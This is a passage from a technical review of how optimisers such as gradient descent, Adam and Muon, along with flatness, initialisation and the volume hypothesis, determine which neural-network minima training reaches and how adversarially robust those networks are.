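For a linear classifier, each of these margins is also a distance in input space, but in a different norm. An attacker whose perturbation is limited in l1 norm does best to change only the input with the largest absolute weight, so the l1 radius is the score divided by that absolute weight. Sign descent keeps the largest weight small, so it maximises the l1 radius. By the same reasoning, coordinate descent maximises the l-infinity radius. The table shows the limits for the training points (1, 0.5), labelled +1,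 and (−1, −0.5), labelled −1.

| Method | Limit direction | l2 radius | l-infinity radius | l1 radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | (1, 0.5) | 1.118 | 0.833 | 1.25 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 1.061 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The margin of sign descent has two names in the literature. Tsilivis and colleagues call it the l1 margin, after the distance between inputs, while Gronich and Vardi call it the l-infinity margin, after the norm of the weights. The second name is more common for Adam.

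### Muon and the spectral margin

The Muon optimiser treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It averages recent gradients, computes the average's singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, and uses UVᵀ as the update. If the average has singular values 3 and 1, both become 1. The method is steepest descent, with momentum, in the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

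Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that the direction Muon converges to is a KKT point of margin maximisation, where the margin is divided by the largest spectral norm of any layer, raised to the power L. They assume that the direction of the weights converges and that the learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L−1), but slowly enough that the step sizes sum to infinity. The network must also be smooth in its weights, which excludes ReLU networks. For Muon without momentum, the theorem of Tsilivis and colleagues covers ReLU networks too.

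In a ReLU network without biases, the score changes by at most the product of the layers' spectral norms per unit of l2 distance. The l2 robust radius is therefore at least as large as the spectral margin.

The norm also affects how the networks' margins compare. One example uses ordinary ReLU neurons and the 100 perpendicular clusters from earlier, half of them positive. In the l2 norm, the parameter margin of the class-average network is seven times that of the network with one neuron per cluster. In the spectral norm, both networks need layers of norm √10 to reach a margin of 1, so both have a spectral margin of 0.1. Muon's spectral margin therefore favours neither class averages nor single clusters here.

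*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, throughout training with weight decay λ, Muon keeps each layer's spectral norm below 1/λ or its initial value, whichever is larger, apart from a small approximation error. The paper uses λ = 0.0005, which gives a limit of 2,000 per layer, far too loose to guarantee a useful robustness radius.

### Adam and the learning rate schedule

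Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m for the gradient and v for its square. The update is

θ_j ← θ_j − η m_j / (√v_j + ε)

where ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If the gradient barely changes within the memory of these averages, m_j is close to the gradient and √v_j to its absolute value. Every weight then moves by about η, as in sign descent.

Late in training, the learning rate determines whether the gradient changes slowly enough for Adam to behave like sign descent. Suppose that it does and that the learning rate follows t^α. The weights then grow like t^(α+1) and the margins like t^(L(α+1)). Since the loss is exponentially small in the margins, its relative change per step is of order t^(L(α+1)−1), which goes to zero only if α is below 1/L − 1. For such schedules, and with ε set to zero, Gronich and Vardi proved in February 2026 that Adam's limit is a KKT point for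 the l-infinity margin. Their assumptions are similar to those for Muon.

Most training runs use a learning rate that falls more slowly or not at all. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, November 2026) analyses these schedules. With a larger learning rate, sign steps would shrink the gradient faster than Adam's denominator, √v, can fall. The average v keeps a share β₂ of its previous value at each step, so √v cannot drop below √β₂ times its previous value. Old gradients therefore keep the denominator large, which makes the updates smaller until the loss falls at the same pace as √v. For the usual β₂ of 0.999, the loss falls tenfold about every 4,600 steps, almost regardless of the schedule.

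If α is above 1/L − 1/2, the ratios between the v_j also freeze. Up to a constant, v_j at step t is β₂^t multiplied by the sum of all past squared gradients, each divided by β₂^s for its step s. In this regime the late gradients are so small that the sum converges to a finite number ω_j. From then on, every v_j shrinks by the same factor per step. Adam has become gradient descent with momentum and a fixed multiplier, 1/√ω_j, on the step size of each weight. Its limit points are KKT points of this problem:

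minimise ½ Σ √ω_j θ_j² subject to y_i f(x_i; θ) ≥ 1 for every i

This holds for any homogeneous network, including ReLU networks. But the ω_j include the large gradients from early in training, so they depend on the initial weights, and so does the margin problem.

| Degree L | l-infinity margin | l-infinity margin under an extra condition | Margin depends on the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | α below −0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | above 0 |
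| 3 | α below −0.67 | −0.67 to −0.17 | above −0.17 |
| 10 | α below −0.9 | −0.9 to −0.4 | above −0.4 |

The extra condition is that the gradient's direction converges to a vector with no zero entries. A constant rate (α = 0) is in the last column for every L above 2.

Gronich and Vardi's results limit which other fixed quantities could describe Adam's preference in the last column. They define an implicit regulariser as a function R(θ) such that, for every separable dataset, each limit direction of Adam is a KKT direction of minimising R under the margin constraints. R must be locally Lipschitz, meaning that it has no jumps or infinitely steep parts. For deep linear networks with one neuron per layer, they proved that only constant functions qualify. For deep linear networks of any width, they proved that the only convex functions that qualify are constant. These results rule out every squared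 norm, but not a non-convex regulariser for wider networks.

The proof uses the network f(x) = b₁⋯b_{L−1}(u·x) and two training points, for example (2, 1) and (M, 0), both labelled +1. If M is large enough, suitable initial weights lead Adam to any direction of u with 0 < u₁ < u₂, where the first point has a smaller margin than the second. The KKT conditions then require the gradient of R to be parallel to the gradient of the first point's margin, so R must be constant on the surface of weights where that margin equals 1. Other datasets give other surfaces, which together force R to be constant everywhere.

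With Adam, robustness also depends on the initialisation. Gradient flow on these two points always brings u to the direction (2, 1), which gives the first point an l2 radius of 2.24. Adam with a constant learning rate can end in the direction (0.9, 1), with a radius of 2.08, or (0.1, 1), with a radius of 1.19.

With a positive ε, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum very late in training, because the denominator is nearly constant once the gradients are much smaller than ε. Tsilivis and colleagues saw this on a pair of MNIST digits. After reaching perfect training accuracy, Adam first increased the l-infinity margin, then reduced it and slowly increased the l2 margin. The second phase began only when the loss was below 10⁻⁷. Gronich and Vardi trained three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 digits and found that schedules with a larger α gave smaller l-infinity margins, as their theory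 predicts, and that an ε of 10⁻⁸ made little difference for most of the run.

### Which optimiser gives more robust networks in practice

*Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compares SGD with two adaptive methods, Adam and RMSProp, on seven datasets. Accuracy on clean test data was similar, but the SGD networks were more accurate under random noise, l2 attacks and l-infinity attacks on every dataset. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap on CIFAR-10. Under an l2 attack of size 32/255, a quarter of the usual budget, the SGD network classified 31.7% of images correctly and the Adam network 13.9%. Clean accuracy was 94.5% for SGD and 93.9% for Adam.

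Ma and colleagues trace the difference to weak patterns in the data. Natural images contain frequencies that can be removed from the training set with almost no loss of accuracy. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the strength of its input, so weights on weak inputs stay small, whereas sign descent moves all weights by the same amount. For example, suppose a linear classifier is trained on two inputs. The first is labelled +1 and has a first coordinate of 1 and 10,000 other coordinates of 0.01. The second is its negative, labelled −1. Gradient descent tends to an l2 radius of 1.41 and an l-infinity radius of 0.020, while sign descent tends to an l2 radius of 1.01 and an l-infinity radius of 0.010.

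SGD's advantage depends on the attack and the data. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that SGD with momentum gave the most robust ordinary CIFAR-10 network against l-infinity attacks but the least robust against l2 attacks, where the adaptive method Adagrad did best. On data made of Gaussian clusters, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) shows that gradient descent learns a linear boundary with a smaller margin than necessary, while Adam learns a non-linear boundary closer to the best possible one. Adam was also more accurate under some changes to the data, particularly where the training set contained a misleading shortcut. SGD puts small weights on weak inputs, which helps against small attacks, but its tendency to learn simple features can hurt when the simplest feature is misleading.

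Yan and colleagues found that adversarial training with Muon produced nearly as much robustness as with SGD, and considerably more than with AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay. When they trained a ResNet-18 against l-infinity attacks, its accuracy under attack was 45.8% with SGD, 43.9% with Muon and 39.6% with AdamW.

### Large steps and gradient noise

A large step size makes some minima unstable. On the one-dimensional loss ½sz², gradient descent with step size η multiplies z by 1 − ηs at every step, so it moves away from the minimum if the curvature s exceeds 2/η. For a network, the corresponding quantity is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) describes how, in full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness typically hovers around 2/η and the loss falls unevenly.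 Cohen and colleagues documented this behaviour, known as the edge of stability, in 2021.

Under squared loss, the sharpness limit of 2/η permanently excludes minima that are too sharp, but under cross-entropy it stops excluding them once the network fits the data well. For a linear classifier, the curvature from one example is p(1 − p)‖x‖², where p is the probability of the correct class, and it approaches 0 as p approaches 1. The classifiers (3, 4) and (10, −10) from the first section, with radii of 2 and 0.71, both have a sharpness of 0.00023 at a margin of 10. Only a step size above 8,800 would make either of them unstable, so the edge of stability cannot favour the robust one at that margin.

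Large steps may therefore matter mainly because they change the path that training takes. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* follows the whole path for a simplified network with one hidden ReLU unit and three training points that no linear classifier can separate. Even with large constant steps, the weights approach a maximum-margin direction. The paper also cites 2023 work in which large learning rates quickly lower the hidden bias at the start of training. Several of the hand-built robust networks in earlier sections rely on negative biases, so large early steps might favour robustness in such networks, but this is a conjecture.

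According to *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025), several studies have shown that large steps also speed up logistic regression on separable data, and *SGD with Large Learning Rates* (2026) extends this theory to random batches and more than two classes. But with a constant step size η, margins grow roughly like ln(ηt) over t steps, so a step size 100 times as large adds only about 4.6 to the margin.

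Noise from random batches fades in the same way as sharpness. The gradient of an example shrinks with its loss, so when all losses approach zero, the differences between batch gradients do too. Noise that persists can have a much stronger effect and remove the influence of the initial weights. Liang and colleagues add random noise to every update and use weight decay, and in their setting a very wide network converges to the same distribution of neurons from practically any start. Their result is for squared loss and doesn't include how long this takes.

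### Whether flat minima are robust minima

A simple argument links flatness to robustness. In a layer that computes Wx, changing the input by δ adds Wδ to the output, and some change to W would add the same amount. A network whose loss changes little under small weight changes should therefore tolerate some input changes too.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) tests this idea. At each step, it looks for the weight change of length at most ρ that raises the loss most, then updates the original weights using the gradient at the changed weights. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, accuracy under the l2 attack rose from 31.7% with SGD to 43.6% with SAM at ρ = 0.1 and 51.8% at ρ = 0.4, and clean accuracy was slightly better than with SGD. The gain under attack was only two to three percentage points for a wider network and for a vision transformer. Adversarial training reached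 84.8% under the same attack.

Their theory also predicts a small effect from SAM. In a linear model with one robust feature and many weak ones, SAM with a small radius ε multiplies the relative weight of the robust feature by about 1 + ⅔ε², an increase of 0.7% for ε = 0.1. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 doubles this relative weight if the weak features have strength 0.2. The linear model is trained to minimise the error rate instead of cross-entropy, so these numbers are at best a rough guide to networks.

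In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) found that adversarially trained networks with flatter minima stay more robust on new images. However, they measured the flatness of the loss on attacked images, not of the ordinary training loss.

The main objection is that confidence alone can make a minimum of cross-entropy flat. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, study a measure called relative sharpness, the squared length of the last layer's weights multiplied by the trace of the second-derivative matrix for that layer. For a linear classifier with a single score, it equals

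‖w‖² ‖x‖² p(1 − p)

At equal margins, relative sharpness tracks robustness. It is 0.0057 for the classifier (3, 4) and 0.045 for the less robust (10, −10). But doubling the second classifier's weights to (20, −20) lowers its relative sharpness to 0.000008 without changing any prediction, which makes it almost 700 times as flat as the more robust classifier.

Walter and colleagues did the same with a trained ResNet-18, multiplying its last-layer weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. As a weak attack progressed, the loss of the flattened networks stayed almost constant for longer and then rose abruptly. They also proved that a flat minimum limits how fast the loss can rise near an example, but the guaranteed radius stops growing as the sharpness goes to zero.

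They then tracked sharpness at each step of a stronger attack within the usual l-infinity budget. It rose as the image approached the decision boundary, where the network is least certain, and fell to nearly zero on the other side. The successful adversarial examples were in flat regions where the network was confidently wrong. Flatness at the training examples therefore does not measure the distance to the boundary. SAM does improve robustness, but the improvement cannot come from low sharpness alone, since rescaling the last layer lowers sharpness without making the network more robust.

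### How slowly gradient descent approaches the most robust boundary

Even if the limit of training is the most robust minimum, gradient descent may take an extremely long time to get near it. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved this for the two-neuron network from the first section. That network's most robust boundary is at x = 0, midway between its two training points, and has a radius of 1.

Once the average exponential loss is below 0.5, each neuron gradually specialises. The first ends up active only on the positive point and the second only on the negative one. From then on, the updates are simple. The first neuron's weight and bias both increase by

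½η exp(−(w₁ + b₁))

and the second neuron's bias increases, while its weight decreases, by

½η exp(−(b₂ − w₂))

The decision boundary is at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The two neurons soon grow at the same rate, so the difference b₂ − b₁ settles at a constant. If the neurons are specialised from the beginning, that constant is half the initial value of w₁ − b₁ + w₂ + b₂. The denominator grows only like ln t. The distance between the boundary and its best position therefore shrinks like 1/ln t for almost every initialisation, and halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps.

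The table shows one run with small steps that starts from w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.2 and zero biases. Training time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

| Training time | Average loss | Boundary x* | Robust radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.031 | 0.214 | 0.786 |
| 1,000 | 0.00099 | 0.154 | 0.846 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.085 | 0.915 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 0.045 | 0.955 |

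Because the biases start at zero, the network begins with the best possible boundary. Training first moves the boundary away, because the smaller neuron has the larger loss and grows faster. It then takes an impractically long time to bring the boundary back.

Smorodinsky and colleagues also proved a lower bound on x* for finite times. If w₁ starts between 2.7 and 3, w₂ between −0.5 and 0, and the biases at zero, then x* is at least 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt)) from time 7 onwards. Only about 0.15% of standard random starts fall in this range. At time 10⁶ the bound is 0.01, well below the 0.085 in the table. Their simulations suggest that the problem is much more common. Of 10,000 random starts, 2,368 reached a low loss, and in about a tenth of those |b₂ − b₁| settled at 1 or more. With a difference of 1, bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the middle would take about e¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴³, steps.

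Still, the network in the table never loses more than about a fifth of its radius. The theorem rules out reaching the optimum quickly, but training can still reach a reasonably robust boundary. Slow convergence harms robustness more when training starts from a fragile classifier. Convergence is also slower in deep networks. If the margins grow like ln t, the weights of a network of degree L grow like (ln t)^(1/L). With three layers, ln t must therefore become eight times as large to halve the relative size of any part of the initial weights that training leaves unchanged.

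The logarithm arises because the step size is fixed while the gradient shrinks with the loss. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite methods for linear classifiers that divide the step by the loss, so that the gap to the maximum margin shrinks as 1/t, but they warn that such large steps could permanently switch off neurons in a ReLU network. Adam also compensates for shrinking gradients. With ε = 0 and a constant learning rate, its margins in a deep network grow in proportion to t. Adam reaches a margin of 50 in about 100,000 steps at β₂ = 0.999, while gradient descent with a step size of 1 needs about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, steps. Adam can reach the late phase in a realistic time, but its limit depends on its starting point.

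### Whether real training runs reach the late phase

The experiments that confirm the limit theorems use unusual settings, such as two classes of digits, 1,024 images, or initial weights 10,000 times smaller than normal. Training of ordinary image classifiers stops much earlier. The network that Soudry and colleagues trained for 4,000 passes had still not met the loss condition of the theorem, and Zhang and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, and Walter and colleagues all trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes. These three groups also used weight decay, which puts the minimum at finite weights, and lowered the learning rate during training, which limits how far the weights can still move.

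Language-model pretraining is even further away. A language model's classes are the possible next tokens (words or word pieces), and text usually allows more than one continuation. When the same context appears with different continuations, the best logits are finite, as they are for repeated images with conflicting labels. A model could in principle memorise the continuation of every long, unique passage, but it has little chance to do so if it sees most passages only once or a few times. In a single pass, each new batch is unseen text, so the average loss cannot fall below the real uncertainty of the text.

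To meet the theorem's condition on a trillion tokens, a model would need an average loss below (ln 2)/10¹², or about 7 × 10⁻¹³. Even if text had an uncertainty of only 0.1 nats per token, the loss would stay more than 100 billion times too high. There is no reason to expect the weights of such a model to grow forever in a fixed direction, and its margin over all training examples is not positive.

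A result on AdamW by Xie and Li (2024), which Gronich and Vardi cite, fits this case better because it does not require a loss of zero. According to this result, AdamW's limit points for smooth models satisfy the KKT conditions for minimising the loss under a bound on the largest weight. This result also describes a limit, which a single pass through the data may not approach.

Training before a network fits its data may matter more than training afterwards. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose labels came from a small network with few non-zero weights. Coordinate descent, which favours such sparse solutions, often did well on new data. When they ran gradient descent until it reached perfect training accuracy and then switched to coordinate descent, test accuracy barely improved. Switching to sign descent instead reduced the margin that coordinate descent favours,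 but left test accuracy about the same or slightly lower. They did not measure robust radii, so it is still unknown whether a late switch changes robustness.

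## Whether gradient descent or the architecture does the selecting

The explanations so far attribute the choice of minimum to gradient descent, through its limit, the features it learns first, its starting weights and its step sizes. Another explanation gives gradient descent a much smaller role. If networks that do well on new data take up most of the weight space that fits the training set, almost any method that fits the data will find one. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) argues for this explanation and calls it the volume hypothesis.

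Weight space is unbounded, so the "volume" of a region here means the probability that weights drawn from a fixed distribution, such as the initialization distribution, fall in that region.

### Guess and check

The guess-and-check procedure tests the hypothesis by removing gradient descent. It repeatedly draws all of a network's weights at random and keeps only the networks that classify every training example correctly. These networks are a fair sample of those that fit the data. If gradient descent starts from the same distribution and its networks behave differently, the difference comes from gradient descent.

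Two earlier models show that both outcomes are possible. The training points are (1, 1), labelled +1, and (−1, −1), labelled −1. The random weights are equally likely to point in any direction.

| Model | Median l2 radius, guess and check | Median l2 radius, limit of gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ | 1.000 | 1.414 |
| u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂ | 1.155 | 1.155 |

Gradient descent does all the selecting in the first model and none in the second. In the first, half of all draws fit the data, and gradient descent takes any draw to the largest possible radius. In the second, almost every draw fits, and training leaves its decision boundary unchanged. The architecture also matters, since squaring the weights raises the median radius of a random fit.

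Guess and check takes a lot of compute. A random guess gets all n two-class labels right with probability 2^(−n), which is one in 65,536 for 16 examples and one in 4.3 billion for 32. Experiments with it therefore use tiny training sets.

### Random sampling on small image datasets

In the main experiment, described in their slides *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues drew the weights of LeNet, a small convolutional network, uniformly between −1 and 1. They kept the networks that fitted 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. LeNet has more than 10,000 weights, and some settings of them fit the training images perfectly but misclassify 10,000 test images. The networks found by this guess-and-check method nevertheless had about the same test accuracy as networks trained by SGD.

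Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training losses, computed after rescaling each layer's weights to a fixed length. They note that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most randomly sampled networks have higher losses. The comparison therefore leaves out part of what gradient descent contributes, since SGD finds low-loss networks far more often than random sampling does.

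Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, identified a second problem. They used SGD and guess and check to collect 2,000 LeNet networks each, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights between −1 and 1, the SGD networks averaged 83.6% test accuracy and the guess-and-check networks 82.8%. With standard, smaller initial weights, the SGD average rose to 96.3%, while the guess-and-check average hardly changed.

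Large initial weights produce large scores, so the loss and its gradient are already tiny when the network first fits the data, and training practically stops before it enlarges the margins. Guess and check looks only at predictions, so the scale of the weights doesn't affect it. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks fitted the data perfectly, but further training still improved the test accuracy of almost all of them. This is hard to reconcile with a strong volume hypothesis, under which a typical network that fits the data should be about as good as a trained one.

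Peleg and Hein then varied the network's width and depth. Widening the network improved SGD but had little effect on guess and check, and the chance that a random network fitted the data stayed the same, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers lowered the accuracy of guess and check and either lowered that of SGD or left it unchanged, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, because their training sets had at most 32 examples.

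### Larger training sets

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 examples in ten classes by estimating volumes instead of sampling networks at random until some fit the training data. Their networks have 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They used the Wang-Landau algorithm from statistical physics, which flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It favours moves to combinations with low estimates and raises the estimate of every combination it visits. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are reliable up to a common factor. The longest run took 645 hours.

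The table gives test accuracies in percent for their smallest network. The "random" columns give the accuracy at which networks that fit the training data are most numerous. The other columns are for networks trained on the full dataset at every step. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

| Training examples | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient training | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient training |
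| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the data grow. The advantage does shrink in percentage points, from 30.2 to 13.5 on MNIST, but the ratio of error rates does not always fall. On MNIST, the random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. With small random batches, the gap in percentage points shrank between 30 and 300 examples for all six combinations of network and dataset, but between 300 and 600 for only three. These results do not establish that the advantage disappears with enough data.

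Yang and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Pakman and colleagues, provide stronger support for the volume hypothesis. They used methods from molecular dynamics to estimate volumes on larger training sets. In many of their models, the most numerous low-loss networks performed at least as well on new data as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. In one case the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) suggests that results from tiny datasets may not carry over to larger ones, because adding data changes the loss and therefore which minima have large volumes.

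*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compares individual functions instead of average accuracies. For each function that fits the training set, it estimates how often SGD reaches it and how often random sampling would return it. The second number is the function's Bayesian posterior probability when the prior is the distribution of random weights. The two numbers correlate closely, and the same tiny fraction of functions accounts for most of the probability in both cases. The paper concludes that SGD is not the main source of the preference for simple functions.

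Peleg and Hein object that the approximation behind this conclusion requires infinitely wide networks. A close correlation also does not rule out selection by SGD, because if the probabilities span dozens of orders of magnitude, SGD could favour one function over another by a factor of 100 and barely affect the correlation. The paper itself treats such departures as second-order effects, but robustness could depend on them.

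Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, also think that training is probably not an exact Bayesian sampler. They defend the weaker claim that the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the volume of the neighbourhood around it. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that randomly drawn weights would closely match the trained model's behaviour with a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000. They also found that networks that overfit have smaller neighbourhoods than networks that do well on new data. The weaker claim predicts this, but the finding does not show that volume is why training avoids overfitted networks.

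### What width and depth do in a solvable model

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved results for both sides in a simpler problem, matrix factorisation. The task is to recover an unknown matrix W* of low rank from a few linear measurements of its entries. The learner writes its guess as a product of d matrices,

W = W_d ⋯ W₂W₁

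with an optional activation function between them. The number of factors d is the depth, and the size of the inner matrices is the width. The training loss is the squared error on the measurements, and the test loss is the squared error on independent measurements that the learner has not seen.

Suppose W* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 6), and the learner sees every entry except the 6. Many matrices fit the three known entries, but only W* has rank one, because a rank-one matrix with those entries must have 2 × 3/1 = 6 in the missing position.

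The first theorem covers activations with σ(−z) = −σ(z), including no activation. As the width grows, the entries of a random W approach independent Gaussian numbers, so in the limit, keeping only the draws that match the known entries gives no information about the missing one. Guess and check then does no better on unseen measurements than a single random draw that ignores the training data. For Gaussian weights, the difference between the two shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. But gradient descent provably recovers the matrix when there are two factors, no activation, small initial weights and suitable measurements. Alexander and colleagues describe this as the first proof of a case in which guess and check is worse than gradient descent.

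Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than any other, so it is close to a matrix of rank one. If W* also has rank one, nearly every deep product that fits the measurements is close to W*. The second theorem shows that the chance of a large test error falls at least as fast as 1/d. The theorem assumes linear networks, suitable measurements and random products rescaled to length one.

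In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, guess and check got worse as width increased and better as depth increased. The same happened with leaky ReLU, which the theorems do not cover. The target in these experiments has exactly the structure that deep random products favour, and image labels need not have it, which may explain why the depth result seems to conflict with Peleg and Hein's. The first theorem also assumes a fixed threshold for the training loss below which guess and check accepts a network, so a stricter threshold at each width might still give good results.

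### Typical and rare solutions

This disagreement can be described using the distinction in statistical physics between typical and rare solutions. Randomly sampling the solutions almost certainly gives a typical one, and its properties follow from counting solutions. Rare solutions also fit the data but make up a negligible share of all solutions. An algorithm that moves through weight space step by step can still regularly reach them.

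Baldassi and colleagues (2015) studied single-layer networks with binary weights that memorise random patterns. They found that typical solutions are isolated and extremely hard for algorithms to find, but that simple learning rules easily reach rare, dense clusters of solutions. Suppose there were 10^1000 isolated solutions and 10^900 clustered ones. Sampling these solutions uniformly would return a clustered one about once in 10^100 draws, but a local search might find only clustered ones.

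*Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020) builds on this work and finds that local entropy predicts performance on new data well in both shallow and deep networks. Local entropy is the logarithm of the volume of low-loss weights within a given distance of a point, and it is closely related to flatness. A solution can have high local entropy and still be rare, because local entropy measures the volume around that solution, not the number of isolated solutions elsewhere.

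Typical solutions can perform well. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, measured volumes for a small network that separates points on spirals. The most numerous zero-error networks had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares typical networks with networks trained by AdamW on modular arithmetic. After both had memorised additional noisy data, the typical networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task and the AdamW networks about 75%. This shows resistance to further changes in the weights, not to changes in the input.

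### Whether typical networks are fragile

The volume hypothesis suggests that adversarial examples may exist because nearly all weights that fit the data give fragile classifiers, so training usually finds one of these. Chiang and colleagues raise this as a question for future work in their slides, and Chiang (2023), in *Reliability of Machine Learning Models in the Real World*, suggests that the architecture's bias "might be a crucial factor".

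Random networks are fragile. Daniely and Shacham (2020) proved that in most ReLU networks with random weights and layers that narrow with depth, most inputs x in d dimensions have an adversarial example at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d. Bubeck and colleagues (2021) extended this to wide two-layer networks and showed that one gradient step on the input finds such an example. Bartlett and colleagues (2021) covered deeper networks with a wide range of layer widths. They attribute the fragility to the networks behaving locally like random linear functions.

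A wide two-layer ReLU network with m neurons, output weights ±1/√m and random incoming weights of variance 1/d shows the size of the effect. For an input of length √d, the score has a standard deviation of √(1/2) across random draws of the weights, and its gradient with respect to the input has a length close to √(1/2). To first order, the distance to the decision boundary is the score's absolute value divided by the gradient's length, which has a median of 0.67 in any high dimension. For d = 10,000 the input has length 100, so at the median distance, changing each coordinate by less than 0.01 is enough to reach the boundary.

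These theorems concern random networks, whereas guess and check keeps only the random networks that fit the training set. For very small training sets, this selection hardly matters. If a random network resists attack at a given input with probability δ and fits the training set with probability p, then at most a fraction δ/p of the networks that fit also resist attack at that input. With p = 1/65,536 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, that fraction is below 0.001%. For 600 examples in ten classes, however, a random labelling fits with probability 10^(−600), and with p that small the bound is uninformative. Typical networks that fit a large dataset could therefore be much more robust than random ones.

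For linear classifiers, the calculation is possible at any size. Take perpendicular training inputs of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, with arbitrary labels.

| Training examples | Median distance to the boundary, guess and check | Distance to the boundary, gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | 100 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 0.67 | 1.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 1 |

As with the frozen weights discussed earlier, the weakness lies in directions that the data do not constrain. Guess and check leaves the weights random in those directions, while gradient descent from small weights keeps them near zero. As the data fill the space, fewer such directions remain, and gradient descent loses most of its advantage at a typical example but keeps a large one at the worst example. With 10,000 training inputs, the closest one typically lies within 0.0001 of the random classifier's boundary,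 while gradient descent keeps all of them at distance 1.

Peleg and Hein provide the most direct evidence from fitted image networks, although they did not test the networks with adversarial attacks. They estimated the l2 distance to the boundary by dividing each score by the largest input gradient found on any training or test image. By this measure, SGD from standard initial weights produced larger margins than guess and check. Widening the network increased the margins strongly for SGD but only slightly for guess and check. Gradient descent thus appears to find networks that are more robust than typical networks that fit the data, at least on tiny datasets.

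A defender of the volume hypothesis can accept this and still attribute the remaining fragility to the architecture. The robust networks built by hand in earlier sections need each neuron to respond to a single example or cluster, often with a carefully placed negative bias. Weights like these probably occupy a tiny share of weight space. Adversarial training finds robust weights in the same architecture, which proves only that they exist. The dependence on the optimiser need not refute the hypothesis either. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that Adam often generalises worse than SGD because it partly undoes the unevenness in the map from weights to functions that gives simple functions more volume.

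That reply implies that the optimiser can override volume. Liu and colleagues showed that the starting weights can too, by reaching bad minima with SGD. Vardi and colleagues showed that on nearly perpendicular data, gradient flow eventually leaves a robust network even if it starts from one. A small volume of robust weights also cannot explain why training would leave them.

The activation that Min and Vidal proposed allows a more direct comparison. Raising each neuron's response to the power p = 3 made trained networks much more robust. If volume were responsible, random networks with p = 3 should be more robust too. Repeating the calculation for a random two-layer network with p = 3 gives a median distance of about 0.50, compared with 0.67 for ordinary ReLU, which is a slight loss of robustness. The architecture matters here because it changes which features gradient descent learns. The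 calculation does not restrict the random networks to those that fit the data, so typical networks that do fit could still behave differently on large training sets.

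## Training methods that lead to more robust minima

A training method can favour robust minima by changing the path gradient descent takes or the objective it minimises. Smaller initial weights change the path, so gradient descent reaches a different minimum of the same loss. Adversarial training changes the objective so that non-robust weights are no longer minima. Weight decay and polynomial activations change both the objective and the path, since they alter the function being minimised and affect which features grow.

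### The adversarial training objective

Adversarial training minimises the average worst-case loss over the training set:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ max_{‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε} loss(x_i + δ_i, y_i; θ)

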